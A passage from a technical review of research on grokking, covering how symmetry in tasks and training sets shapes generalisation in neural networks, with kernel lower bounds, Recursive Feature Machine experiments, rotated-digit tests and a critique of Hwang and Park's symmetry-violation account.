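The reason is easiest to see for a very wide network, where the randomness of the starting weights averages out. If the network's kernel is unaffected by renaming, it can depend only on whether two cells share a row or a column, because renaming preserves nothing else. The score for an answer at an unseen cell is then a constant plus a row term plus a column term. But every answer occurs exactly once in each row and column of the addition table, so the best such score over the whole table is a constant.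 Fitting only part of the table makes things worse, because the row term tends to give higher scores to answers that already appear in that row's training cells, and these are all wrong for an unseen cell.

The theorem concerns squared error, and Mohamadi and colleagues point out that a predictor can have a large squared error and still rank the right answer first. They leave open whether a similar bound holds for accuracy. The row-and-column argument suggests that accuracy would be poor too, at least for the averaged kernel.

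They also proved that, in a version of the task where the network receives a, b and c and judges whether c is the sum, the starting kernel of a moderately wide network can fit any consistent training labels. We would therefore expect perfect training accuracy without generalisation while a network behaves like a kernel method.

### Small weights and p^(5/3) examples

Training remains permutation-equivariant throughout but eventually succeeds. Once the kernel starts to change, the functions in the weighted sum depend on the labels, so the lower bound no longer applies. Something must then lead the network to a solution that generalises.

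Mohamadi and colleagues found a sufficient condition in the size of the largest weight, ignoring its sign. They chose this measure because AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay that many grokking experiments use, tends to limit it. The margin of a training example is the score of the correct answer minus the highest other score. Doubling every weight in their network multiplies all the scores by eight, so a margin is meaningful only relative to the size of the weights. They considered networks whose width is proportional to p, and at least 8p, and whose smallest training margin is close to the best possible when no weight exceeds 1. Any such network has an error rate of at most about

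√(p^(5/3)/n),

up to logarithmic factors. The number of examples must therefore grow somewhat faster than p^(5/3), but this is a shrinking share of the p² pairs. For the version of the task with a, b and c as inputs, their bound is about p² of the p³ triples.

The difference from the kernel bound is smaller at the sizes people use. For p = 113, p^(5/3) is about 2,600, or 21 per cent of the table, and the theorem leaves out constants and logarithms that could easily outweigh the saving. The trend with p is more informative. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the fraction of the table needed for generalisation fell from 33 per cent at p = 47 to 20 per cent at p = 211. A fraction proportional to p^(−1/3) would fall by the same factor, about 0.61. Two sizes can't establish a power law, and the experiments used a different type of network, but a constant fraction fits these results badly.

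The theorem does not establish whether training finds such a network. Mohamadi and colleagues built one by hand from angles, so such networks exist. They then trained networks with a very small penalty on the largest weight, and that weight did not grow with p. This makes it plausible that training satisfies the condition, though they did not prove it.

### When the kernel changes

The explanation also requires the network to fit its training data while its kernel is nearly fixed, and the kernel to change afterwards. Mohamadi and colleagues observed this order in a one-layer transformer as well as in their two-layer networks. They also shrank the starting weights. A network with tiny weights must increase them a great deal before it can fit anything, so it leaves the kernel regime earlier. As expected, the delay between fitting and generalisation shrank and eventually disappeared, although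 training as a whole became slower. This intervention is stronger evidence than the measurements alone, which show only that the kernel and the test accuracy change at similar times.

Later work supports the claim that much of the learning comes after fitting. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31 and examined a period fixed in advance, from update 4,500 to update 12,000. Throughout, every network classified all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8 per cent. Test accuracy nevertheless rose from zero to above 90 per cent, and the share of hidden activity that depended only on a + b rose from about 2 to 12 per cent. A separate output layer, fitted to the hidden features using only the training pairs, reached 90 per cent test accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network did, so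 the features became useful well before the network's own output layer made good use of them. The researchers' optimiser takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient, which may keep features changing when an ordinary optimiser would slow down.

In a single run in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), a network trained on addition modulo 17 fitted its training data after about 400 steps and passed 90 per cent test accuracy after about 10,500. A description based on the network's kernel at step 2,000 became inaccurate over the rest of training.

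Some structure may form earlier, however. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports extracting angles from networks that scored only 0.40 per cent and using those angles to build idealised networks that scored 95.8 per cent. The same method gave substantial accuracy from networks that had fitted their training data but not yet generalised. The researchers supplied the correct form of the solution, which accounts for part of that accuracy, but the angles came from the networks. The evidence therefore fits better with a small early change that already contains some of the right structure, followed by a much larger one, than with feature learning that starts only after overfitting.

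### Missing answers and periodic units

Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, proved a different lower bound, which holds for any learner that is equivariant to renaming the answers, whether or not its kernel is fixed. Suppose K of the p possible answers are missing from the training set. The learner has no way to tell these answers apart, so when one of them is correct it can do no better than guess among the K. Its expected error rate is therefore at least (K − 1)/p. With p = 113 and 200 random examples, an average of 19 answers are missing, so the expected error rate is at least about 16 per cent. For large p, reaching an error rate ε takes at least about p(ln(1/ε) − 1) examples.

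The training sets in the standard experiment almost always include every possible answer. The bound matters more for the task Huang and Li studied, the sum of m numbers modulo p, because it has pᵐ possible sequences and a number of examples proportional to p can be a tiny fraction of them.

They found that networks can nearly achieve the bound if units that compute a sine replace the usual hidden units. Two sine units are enough for an exact solution at any fixed m. One computes the sine of the angle that represents the sum, the other computes its cosine, and the output layer combines them into the score cos(2π(y − c)/p) for each candidate c, where y is the true sum. If the width stays constant, any sine network that fits about p examples, up to logarithmic factors, generalises.

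The usual alternative is the ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero. A ReLU network without added constants can be exact only if its width grows in proportion to m. It also can't be exact at two lengths unless they leave the same remainder modulo p. In the proof of this second limit, the networks receive only the number of times each value occurs, so three 1s and four 1s give inputs that differ only in scale. Scaling the input scales all the network's scores equally, so its top answer is the same for both, but the correct answers are 3 and 4.

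Huang and Li trained sine and ReLU networks on sums of 2 to 19 numbers and tested them on sums of up to 811 numbers. With enough data, the sine networks were nearly perfect at all lengths, while the ReLU networks fell to chance on long sums. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to ReLU because the experiment left out the added constants, and the theorem about two lengths holds only without them. But the sine networks also lacked these constants and still did well. Sine units also reduced the number of examples that a one-layer transformer needed to learn to add three numbers modulo 97.

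Building in periodicity with sine activations leaves the learner's symmetry intact, because the weights for the different values still start as independent random draws. A sine network therefore treats every consistent renaming of the values alike, just as a ReLU network does. Its advantage is that it can represent periodic functions with very few units. Encoding the inputs as angles would remove the symmetry, because the encoding would distinguish the usual order of the numbers from a renamed one. Huang and Li cite earlier evidence that such encodings speed up learning and reduce grokking.

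### Where the structure of addition comes in

The learner's symmetry doesn't change during training, so it can't explain why the network eventually succeeds. The symmetry and a nearly fixed kernel together explain the early failure well. The later success depends on feature learning and a preference for small weights, and the structure of addition matters because it makes a solution with small weights possible.

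Gu and colleagues made this connection precise for the sum of the squares of all the weights, which ordinary weight decay reduces. Among the networks that fit the training cells with a margin of at least 1, they considered those with the smallest sum of squares. For any fixed fraction of training cells, even the worst of these networks approaches 100 per cent test accuracy as the addition table grows. The same holds for the table of any finite abelian group, one in which the order of combination makes no difference.

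The proof first constructs a network with small weights that computes the whole table, using a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the table's size. This network also fits the training cells, so the network with the smallest weights that fits them can't have larger weights. The proof then shows that functions with such small weights are too limited in variety for one of them to fit a random sample of cells and still be wrong on a constant fraction of the table. No learner can have such a guarantee for a random Latin square, because so many squares agree with any partial table that the chance of reaching any fixed positive accuracy tends to zero.

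They conjecture that a full solution with small weights is necessary as well as sufficient for this kind of guarantee. It is still unclear which tables have one. On the 64-row table for the rotations and reflections of a regular 32-sided polygon, where the order of combination matters and the theorem doesn't apply, their networks reached a median accuracy of 87 per cent. The theorem also describes an idealised end of training, and their experiments don't show that actual runs reach it. Both the theorem and the p^(5/3) bound assume that the training cells are a random sample of the table.

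## Symmetry in the choice of training examples

A random sample of the table is almost never symmetric. For p = 61, the off-diagonal cells form 1,830 mirror-image pairs under the swap, and a symmetric training set must contain both members of each pair or neither. Tomàs and colleagues built training sets that met this condition. Their learner succeeds when trained on a random half of the table, but it failed when trained on a symmetric set containing 98 per cent of the table.

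### The Recursive Feature Machine

The learner was the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), the feature-learning kernel method that Mallinar and colleagues had applied to arithmetic tables. It compares cells through a feature matrix M, which has one row and one column for each of the 2p input digits. The entry for two digits sets how much similarity it adds when one cell contains one of them and the other cell contains the other. M starts as the identity matrix, so at first only the same value in the same slot counts. RFM then repeats two steps:

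1. It fits a kernel predictor to the training cells. The quadratic kernel is K(x,x′) = (xᵀMx′)², and the Gaussian kernel is exp(−(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)/2.5).
2. It measures how the predictor's p scores change as each input digit changes. At each training cell, these derivatives form a matrix J with p rows and 2p columns. RFM averages JᵀJ over the training cells (the average gradient outer product) and uses the square root of the result as the next M.

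An entry of this average is large and positive when changing either of its two digits has much the same effect on the scores. If a 5 in slot a and a 5 in slot b affect the scores in much the same way, the next kernel treats those two digits as similar.

With p = 61 and a random half of the table used for training, both kernels reached 100 per cent test accuracy, and the part of M that links values of a to values of b had diagonal stripes. The entry for a = i and b = j depended only on i − j modulo p, which makes this part of M a circulant matrix.

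Stripes suit addition because of how the kernel compares (a,b) with (a′,b′). It adds the entry for a − b′ to the entry for a′ − b, and these are the same entry whenever a + b = a′ + b′. If the stripes have different values, squaring the total makes cells with equal sums more similar on average than other cells. The particular values hardly matter. Mallinar and colleagues filled the stripes with random numbers and gave them to a Gaussian kernel method with no feature learning, which did better than the RFM that learned its own features.

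### Leaving out the diagonal

Tomàs and colleagues then used the 61 diagonal cells (a,a) as the test set and the other 3,660 cells for training. Test accuracy was 0 per cent with both kernels. When they moved one random cell from the training set to the test set, accuracy with the Gaussian kernel rose to 98 per cent, or about 61 of the 62 test cells. The training set had one fewer example, but it was no longer symmetric because it still contained the moved cell's mirror image.

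The quadratic kernel needed many more moves, as did both kernels on multiplication modulo 61. For multiplication, the held-out cells were those with b = 35a, which stay fixed under the reflection that sends (a,b) to (b/35, 35a).

| Task and kernel | Cells moved | Test accuracy | Expected from the reflection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, Gaussian | 1 | 98% | 2% |
| Addition, quadratic | 100 | 62% | 60% |
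| Addition, quadratic | 200 | 91% | 72% |
| Multiplication, Gaussian | 10 | 13% | 14% |
| Multiplication, Gaussian | 20 | 98% | 25% |
| Multiplication, quadratic | 100 | 65% | 61% |
| Multiplication, quadratic | 200 | 97% | 73% |

The last column is a calculation to help interpret the results. The moved cells become part of the test set, and most of them still have a mirror image in the training set. A model that had learned only the reflection would get those cells right and the original held-out cells wrong. The quadratic kernel's 62 per cent is therefore little evidence of wider generalisation, but its 91 per cent is good evidence. The Gaussian kernel on multiplication likewise showed no visible progress after 10 moves but had almost completely recovered after 20.

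When the researchers moved cells in mirror-image pairs, which keeps the training set symmetric, accuracy stayed near zero however many pairs they moved. Moving some of the diagonal cells into the training set did not help either, so a lack of examples in which a number is added to itself was not the cause.

The same thing can happen with a single missing cell. Combining the swap with the p opposing shifts gives p reflections, (a,b) → (b−k, a+k), and only the one with k = b − a leaves the cell (a,b) fixed. A training set that lacks only that cell is therefore symmetric under that reflection, and RFM got the missing cell wrong. With two cells missing, RFM succeeded unless the same reflection fixed both, which happens for one in 62 random pairs.

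### Why the kernel stops at the swap

After training without the diagonal, the part of M linking a to b had one prominent stripe, for equal values, instead of many. M was then close to the sum of the identity and the matrix that swaps the two slots. With that sum as M, xᵀMx′ counts matches between slots as well as within them. The cells (2,5) and (5,2) score 2, the same as (2,5) with itself, so the kernel treats the two cells as identical. This is correct for addition, and it covers every cell off the diagonal. But (5,5) is its own mirror image, so the swap does not connect it to any training cell.

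On the original split, the failure follows from the symmetry of the training set. Adding the same number to both inputs, or multiplying both by the same nonzero number, maps the off-diagonal cells onto themselves and renames the answers consistently. RFM is equivariant under these renamings and involves no randomness, so they cannot change its feature matrix M. Combinations of these operations can turn any two different values into any other two. In every round, the part of M linking a to b can therefore contain only two distinct numbers, one for equal values and one for unequal values.

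With such features, the score for an answer at (5,5) depends only on how often that answer occurs in row 5 and column 5 of the training set. The right answer, 10, never occurs there, and every wrong answer occurs twice, so all 60 wrong answers tie and the right one comes either first or last. A kernel that gives higher scores to the answers of similar cells puts it last, which explains why accuracy was 0 per cent rather than the 1.6 per cent of random guessing.

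This derivation does not cover the runs in which the researchers moved mirror-image pairs. Removing arbitrary pairs destroys the symmetry under shifts and multiplications and leaves only the swap, which is not enough to determine the features. RFM still failed in these runs, but this is an experimental result without a proof. It also failed on similar splits for a group of 55 elements and for addition modulo 32. Addition modulo 32 allows larger symmetry groups because 32 is not prime, and there the researchers held out the fixed cells of up to eight reflections at once.

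### Features that start with a reflection

The orbit test for p = 29, in which a built-in reflection predicted the kernel's correct answers, reverses this experiment. The training set was random and so not symmetric, but RFM started with the feature matrix learned in a run without the diagonal, and it never lost that reflection. Tomàs and colleagues repeated the test for all 29 reflections, on both addition and subtraction, and the orbit of the training set matched the correct answers every time.

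They also held out the cells with b = a + 10, which left a training set symmetric under one reflection, but started with features that encoded a different reflection, the swap. Each held-out cell had a mirror image under the swap in the training set, and test accuracy was 100 per cent. When they removed some of those mirror images, RFM got exactly the corresponding test cells wrong. When they removed all of them, it got every test cell wrong.

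These results support the proposed mechanism more strongly than the original failure does, because predictions for the same held-out cells go from right to wrong as the researchers remove the cells' mirror images. They also show that an asymmetric training set is neither sufficient nor necessary for success. A random half of the table was not enough when the features started with a reflection, and a symmetric set worked when they started with a suitable reflection. Tomàs and colleagues concede that asymmetry is not necessary, and add that other kernels or models may behave differently on the same split.

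They also note that addition is unusual because its symmetries connect any two cells with the same answer. Few real datasets have this property. For example, no rotation or shift turns one person's handwritten 5 into another's, so knowing every symmetry of the digits would still leave much to learn.

### Transformers on mirrored training sets

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained one-layer transformers on 55 per cent of the table for p = 61. They included each cell only together with its mirror image, so the swap could not supply the answer to any test cell. All ten runs still finished with a test accuracy of about 99 per cent or more. Transformers can therefore generalise from symmetric training data, although the kernels that Tomàs and colleagues studied may need the symmetry to be broken.

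The transformers learned the swap early. In runs on a random third of the table, the test cells with a mirror image in the training set usually reached 90 per cent accuracy within about 500 updates. The other test cells took about 1,800 updates to reach even 10 per cent. The transformers represent a number the same way in either slot, which makes the swap easy to learn. Unlike RFM, they went on to learn the rest of the task.

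In a symmetric training set, the second example in each mirrored pair added little information. The mirrored 55 per cent and the random 33 per cent each contained roughly 1,040 distinct pairs, ignoring order. Generalisation began at about the same time in both, but took longer to complete with the mirrored set. A mirrored 33 per cent contained only 622 distinct pairs, and the one network trained on it did not generalise within 15,000 updates.

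Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved that a network can generalise even when the whole diagonal is left out of training. Their theorem covers two-layer networks trained on the cells for which b − a is a nonzero square modulo p, with p at least 101. Test accuracy rises from zero to 100 per cent, including on the diagonal. When p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, as 101 does, −1 is a square modulo p, so this training set is symmetric under the swap. But the proof uses specially constructed starting weights and, at p = 101, more than half a million hidden units. It shows that success is possible with a symmetric training set, but not how often ordinary training would succeed.

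The network's random starting weights probably account for part of the difference between the two learners. RFM starts from the same matrix every time, so its features have whatever symmetry the training set has. The network's starting weights don't have that symmetry, so a single run can break it even if the average over many runs can't.

### Handwritten digits with a missing pose

Images raise the same problem in a more practical form. A child sees toys from every side but heavy furniture from only a few. Would a network with similar experience recognise an overturned sofa? Perin and Deny (2025), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested whether networks extend an invariance from classes seen in every pose to a class seen in only some.

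They rotated every image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to eight angles 45 degrees apart. They then removed the upright images of one digit, such as 5, from the training set, but kept the other digits at all eight angles. They repeated this for each of the ten digits with three kinds of network: a fully connected network, a convolutional network (which slides small filters across the image) and a vision transformer (which processes the image as a sequence of patches).

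Each network was about as accurate on new images in familiar poses as on its training images, but all three were considerably worse on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, so there was no sign of grokking. Accuracy improved steadily when Perin and Deny used more angles, and with enough angles the networks classified the missing pose correctly.

The training set was adequate for the orbit argument. On average, it contained about six of the seven rotated copies of each upright 5, all labelled 5. But the argument also assumes that the network is invariant, and it was not.

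The digits 6 and 9 are a partial exception, since a half-turn makes each look like the other. If the upright 6s are missing, the training set still contains very similar images labelled 9, so even a perfectly invariant network would have trouble classifying upright 6s. This affects only two of the ten digits, so it can't explain the general result.

### Class separation and orbit density

Perin and Deny explain the failure with the theory of infinitely wide networks, which behave like kernel methods with a fixed kernel. Their simplest case uses N rotations of one image from each of two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The 2N points alternate between the classes around a ring, and the similarity of two points depends only on how many steps apart they are.

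Any pattern of labels on the ring is then a sum of waves. Each wave has an eigenvalue λ, a number that measures how easily the kernel can produce that wave. The correct labels, +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, form the fastest possible wave, whose eigenvalue is λ_N. If one point is missing from training, the error of the prediction there is

(1/λ_N) ÷ (the average of 1/λ over all 2N waves).

The prediction has the correct sign if this is less than 1.

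In an example with two rotations of each image, every image has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.2 to the other image in its class. If neighbours from different classes have a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The error is 5 ÷ 1.99, or about 2.5, so the missing point gets the wrong label. If the similarity between these neighbours falls to 0.1, the eigenvalues are 1.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0. The error is then 0.95, which is just low enough for the missing point to get the right label.

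The example shows the effect of class separation, which raises λ_N. Denser orbits also help. With more angles, neighbouring rotations of an image become more alike, many of the waves between the slowest and the fastest get very small eigenvalues, and the average of 1/λ grows. In both cases the kernel succeeds because the missing image lies close to training images of its own class. An upright 5 gets the right label if slightly tilted 5s are similar enough to it. When the angles are far apart, a rotated copy may look less like the original than another digit does. Perin and Deny give the example of an upside-down 4, which can look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

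Real digits don't alternate evenly around a ring, so the researchers had to average the similarities to make the formula apply. The formula still tracked the exact errors of very wide networks on pairs of digits. It also reproduced, though more roughly, how the accuracy of an ordinary trained network rose with the number of angles.

The formula worked less well for a convolutional network that averages its features over all positions in the image. This network made surprisingly small errors on rotated digits, perhaps because rotated copies share many small local patterns. It made no errors on digits shifted sideways, because averaging over positions makes it exactly invariant under shifts. A convolutional network without the averaging did not generalise well even to shifts.

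### Do ordinary networks lack a mechanism?

Ordinary networks learn modular addition without any built-in preference for the opposing shifts, and Hwang and Park observed them acquiring symmetries of the task as they learned. Taken literally, this contradicts Perin and Deny's conclusion that conventional networks "have no mechanism to learn symmetries" that their designers have not built in. The lower bound for fixed kernels also implies failure on addition, but it no longer applies once a network's kernel changes. Perin and Deny acknowledge this gap and say they can't rule out that networks learn symmetries when their features change.

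But they also have experimental evidence. They trained networks of ordinary width, whose kernels were free to change, and long training still did not help. The digit task differs from the addition task in at least two ways that could matter. In the standard addition experiment, the missing cells are scattered at random over the table, whereas the digit experiment removes an entire pose of one class. Rotations also connect each digit image to only seven others, while the opposing shifts connect all the cells with the same sum. No experiment described here varies these factors one at a time, so we can't tell which of them prevents late generalisation.

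Other work on images suggests that invariance does spread between classes, but unreliably. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studied datasets in which a few classes have many examples and most have few. The networks were much less invariant on the small classes, even to changes that affect every class alike, such as lighting, and rebalancing the data did not remove the difference.

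*Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (2021) describes networks trained on some objects in every orientation and on others in only a few. The networks became invariant to orientation for the second group too, but only at certain orientations.

The most favourable evidence for transfer between classes comes from *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021). Convolutional networks trained on transformed images of as few as 50 objects, from ten classes, could then recognise transformed objects from new classes. In a test with five alternatives, they chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time for changes such as rotation and size, and about 70 per cent of the time for changes of viewpoint. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that such networks have no mechanism for extending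 an invariance to new classes. All these results fit a weaker version of Perin and Deny's conclusion, that ordinary training on some classes in every pose does not guarantee the same invariance for a class shown in only some poses.

In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) later added an explicit mechanism for rotation by training a network together with a matrix that acts on its internal representation as a rotation acts on the image. Applying the matrix repeatedly represents larger rotations, including ones outside the training range. They trained on digits turned by up to 72 degrees either way and tested at ten angles around the full circle. Outside the training range, accuracy fell sharply for a comparable network without the matrix but stayed almost level for the network with it.

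The network learned the matrix from examples, so nobody had to specify what a rotation does to an image. However, training required the angle of every image, and at test time the network estimated the angle by comparing the image with stored examples. The researchers left out the digit 9 to avoid confusion with 6. They also report that no method of this kind has yet worked on large, complex datasets outside the range of its training data.

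## Does generalisation arrive when a network acquires the task's symmetry?

Dinh and Deny had to give their network a mechanism for rotation. Hwang and Park argue that on tasks with exact rules, networks acquire the symmetries without such help, and generalise when they do. Their paper, which came out in March 2026 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML that year, makes the strongest case so far for symmetry as a cause of generalisation, because it goes beyond modular arithmetic and includes an intervention.

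### Laws, violations and three stages

They trained one-layer transformers on three kinds of task, each with its own laws.

| Task | What the network predicts | Laws | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic, p = 113 | x + y, x − y, (x + y)², (x + y)³, xy or x + xy + y | Commutativity and associativity | 30% |
| Graph distances | The number of steps between two points by the shortest route | Triangle equality: d(a,c) = d(a,b) + d(b,c) when b is on a shortest route from a to c | 80% |
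| Comparisons | Whether a statement such as "a is older than b" is true | Transitivity: if a < b and b < c, then a < c | 20% |

The graphs were a path and a ring of 64 points, grids in two and three dimensions, a cylinder and a seven-dimensional hypercube. Some of the arithmetic operations don't satisfy the usual laws, so Hwang and Park used related identities for them, such as x − (−y) = y − (−x) for subtraction.

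They call all of these laws symmetries and measure how far a network departs from them. For commutativity, let P(c) be the probability that the network gives to the answer c at (a,b), and Q(c) the probability at (b,a). The violation is

½ Σ (P(c) − Q(c)) log(P(c)/Q(c)),

summed over all answers c. This is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero when they are identical. With two possible answers, 90 and 10 per cent against 80 and 20 per cent gives 0.04, while 90 and 10 against 10 and 90 gives 1.76.

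The other laws involve more predictions. For associativity, the researchers compare the predictions for (a + b) + c and a + (b + c). For graphs, they combine the network's probabilities for d(a,b) and d(b,c) into probabilities for their sum, then compare these with its prediction for d(a,c). For comparisons, they add the log-odds that a exceeds b to the log-odds that b exceeds c, then compare the sum with the direct prediction for a and c.

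In their account, training then goes through three stages. In memorisation, the network fits its training examples. In symmetry acquisition, the violation falls although the training loss is already close to zero, and test accuracy reaches 100 per cent. In geometric organisation, the vectors that represent the inputs settle into a few dimensions, where they form a circle for modular addition and a grid for comparisons. Hwang and Park attribute this last stage mainly to weight decay, which favours solutions with small weights among those that obey the laws.

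Other work supports the view that geometry comes late in this sequence. The rank of a network's weight matrices, roughly the number of directions they use, tends to fall as test accuracy rises, and some researchers have proposed that pressure towards low rank causes grokking. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) concludes that the fall in rank is a sign of grokking and not its cause.

The proof that the two laws of addition lead to a circle is less convincing, because the result follows mostly from an assumption rather than from the laws. The proof assumes that the values lie in a closed, continuous, one-dimensional group, and the circle is the only connected group of that kind.

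### The evidence

Hwang and Park ran each task with 20 random seeds and plotted the symmetry violation at various points in training. Runs below a certain level, which differed between tasks, had reached perfect test accuracy, and runs above it generally had not. Weight decay, the main force in the third stage, is not necessary for generalisation, since their two-layer network learned addition without it when trained on 80 per cent of the table.

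Adding the violation to the training loss, so that training reduced it directly, led networks to reach perfect test accuracy sooner in all three kinds of task. The speed-ups were larger than those from penalties that favour low-dimensional representations. They were also more consistent than those from GrokFast, a method that amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient, which sped up learning on some tasks and slowed it on others. The largest speed-up, up to a hundredfold, was in the two-layer network without weight decay.

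### What the laws determine

Commutativity and associativity can't by themselves lead a network to addition. Multiplication modulo p obeys both laws, and so does a table with 0 in every cell. A network that gives all 113 answers equal probability never violates commutativity, but it is right less than 1 per cent of the time. Similarly, a distance of 0 between every two points satisfies the triangle equality, and a complete reversal of the true order is still transitive. These laws can identify the right answers only in combination with labels.

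The orbit argument also does not apply directly to most of them. Swapping a and b transforms the input, but associativity, the triangle equality and transitivity relate several outputs to one another. The cells that associativity connects depend on the answers in other cells, because comparing (a + b) + c with a + (b + c) requires first knowing a + b and b + c.

With enough labels, however, associativity yields the opposing shifts. Suppose a network gives the answer f(x,y) and has fitted the training cells 2 + 2 = 4, 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 2 = 0 modulo 5. If it is associative, then

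f(1,4) = f(1, f(2,2)) = f(f(1,2), 2) = f(3,2) = 0,

which is correct. The step from (1,4) to (3,2) is an opposing shift by 2. In general, f(x,y) must equal f(x + k, y − k) whenever (x,k) and (k, y − k) are training cells, and if (x + k, y − k) is a training cell too, its label gives the answer.

For p = 113, there are 113 values of k to try. With 30 per cent of the table used for training, all three cells for a given k are in the training set with probability 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, so an unseen cell has about three such derivations on average. About 95 per cent of unseen cells have at least one, and these cells can then be used to derive practically all the rest. At an 80 per cent training share, the average is about 58 derivations per cell. Commutativity is much weaker. Even at that share, it would determine only about 80 per cent of the unseen cells off the diagonal, so it can't account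 for perfect accuracy on its own.

The premises are therefore strong enough for the conclusion, but a network can learn a table of this kind even when the table does not literally obey the laws. Of the 17,280 renamed versions of the addition table modulo 5, only 720 are commutative and only 30 are associative. The renamed table shown earlier is not commutative, since 0 and 2 give 4 but 2 and 0 give 1. For p = 97, a random renaming has practically no chance of preserving either law, yet the networks of Gu and colleagues generalised on all ten of their renamed tables.

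A renamed table does obey renamed laws, as Hwang and Park could point out, just as subtraction obeys a substitute for commutativity. But nobody can write those laws down without knowing the renaming, which means knowing the answers. The opposing shifts are a better candidate for what all these networks have in common, because after any renaming of rows, columns and answers, they still relabel rows and columns separately and preserve the answer.

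### Is the violation a second measure of accuracy?

The appendix that defines the violation does not specify whether the modular pairs come from the training set, the held-out cells or both. They almost certainly include held-out cells. Once a network has fitted its training cells, it answers them confidently and correctly, so a violation measured only on them would be close to zero by the end of memorisation and could hardly track later changes.

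If the researchers sampled cells from the whole table, then at a 30 per cent training share, 42 per cent of mirror-image pairs have exactly one cell in the training set. In those pairs, agreement between the two cells means that the held-out one is right. In another 49 per cent, both cells are held out, and they can agree on a wrong answer.

With associativity, zero violation is almost the same condition as perfect accuracy. A network that is confidently right everywhere obeys both laws, and a network that fits the training cells and obeys associativity everywhere is right practically everywhere, by the derivation above. We would therefore expect a violation threshold to separate solved from unsolved runs whatever caused the network to generalise. The plots in the appendix strengthen this connection because they use the largest violation in any single instance, and one wrong cell can produce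 a large violation and also prevents perfect accuracy.

Still, checking commutativity requires no labels, so it could be a useful warning sign on data whose answers nobody knows. But commutativity doesn't mark when a network generalises. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's transformers, test cells with a mirror image in the training set were mostly right well before the others began to improve.

Other quantities also show thresholds. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that five networks of equal width generalised at nearly the same average weight size, 0.0219 with a standard deviation of 0.0032. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports similar consistency in spectral entropy, which is low when a few directions dominate. Its normalised value fell to 0.605 at the transition for modular addition and 0.589 for both subtraction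 and multiplication. We can't infer from a threshold alone which of these quantities causes generalisation.

Hwang and Park also suggest how networks learn the laws. They argue that when a training set contains both (a,b) and (b,a), repeated exposure to the pattern leads the network to internalise it. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that counts against this. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97, without weight decay. When they chose the half at random, the network generalised late, as usual. When they kept each (a,b) and (b,a) together, either both in the training set or both outside it, validation accuracy stayed low for all ten seeds.

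So the training set with the most examples of commutativity was the one that failed. Tian and colleagues explain the result by counting the swap's orbits. A random half of the table includes at least one cell from about 75 per cent of them, and the mirrored half from only 50 per cent. They then lowered this coverage in two ways. When they shrank a random training set, generalisation appeared between 64 and 70 per cent coverage, and when they kept more pairs together, it appeared between 65 and 68 per cent. Mirrored examples also added little for Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's transformers, although those did generalise from a mirrored 55 per cent of a smaller table.

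### What the added loss tells the network

Because the measure overlaps heavily with accuracy, the causal claim depends on the intervention, in which Hwang and Park changed the training objective. Generalisation then came sooner across arithmetic, graphs and comparisons. It also came sooner when they varied the initial size of the weights and the scale of the outputs, two settings known to affect grokking. A mere correlation between the measure and generalisation would not produce these results.

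*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) provides independent support, reporting that rigid geometric constraints built into a transformer sped up learning only when they matched the task's symmetry. The constraints failed on the table for combining rearrangements of five objects, where the order of combination matters.

But besides encouraging a symmetry, the added loss may give the network information about unlabelled cells. Ordinary training uses only the labelled cells. A loss that requires (a,b) and (b,a) to agree also constrains the network at unlabelled cells, and if one of the two has a label, the loss in effect passes that label to the other. If the loss also requires associativity, it and the labels together determine practically the whole table. The researchers don't specify which inputs the loss covers. If it compared only training cells with each other, the labels would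 already enforce agreement and the loss would add almost nothing, so the large gains suggest that it reached unlabelled cells.

The paper describes an associativity loss that compares equivalent computation paths, but does not specify whether the inner sums a + b and b + c are the network's own predictions or the true values. If they are the true values, the loss compares the cells (a + b, c) and (a, b + c), which always differ by an opposing shift. The researchers would then be supplying the invariance that the network is supposed to discover.

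For graphs, the problem is clearer. Hwang and Park measure the violation on triples in which b is on a shortest route from a to c. Finding these triples requires the true distances, including some that the network has yet to predict. If the added loss uses the same triples, as their description implies, it gives the network information about unseen pairs. For comparisons, they also order the triples by true rank, but this reveals less because the rule for adding log-odds would hold for triples in any order.

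So the intervention shows that adding a loss based on a symmetry helps a network generalise. It is weaker evidence that networks trained without this loss generalise because they acquire the symmetry.

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, using 30 per cent of the table, and added an extra term to the loss. Howe sorted the training examples into groups, and the extra term pulled together the internal representations of examples in the same group and pushed different groups apart. Grouping by a + b added no label information, because it used only the labels the network already had. Howe also tried grouping by a − b, a coherent but wrong rule, and grouping at random.

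| Grouping | Runs that generalised | Median time, relative to the same seed with no extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| By a + b | 22 of 30 | 0.80 to 1.22, depending on the strength of the loss |
| By a − b | 14 of 15 | 1.25 |
| Random | 0 of 20 | At least 2.2 |

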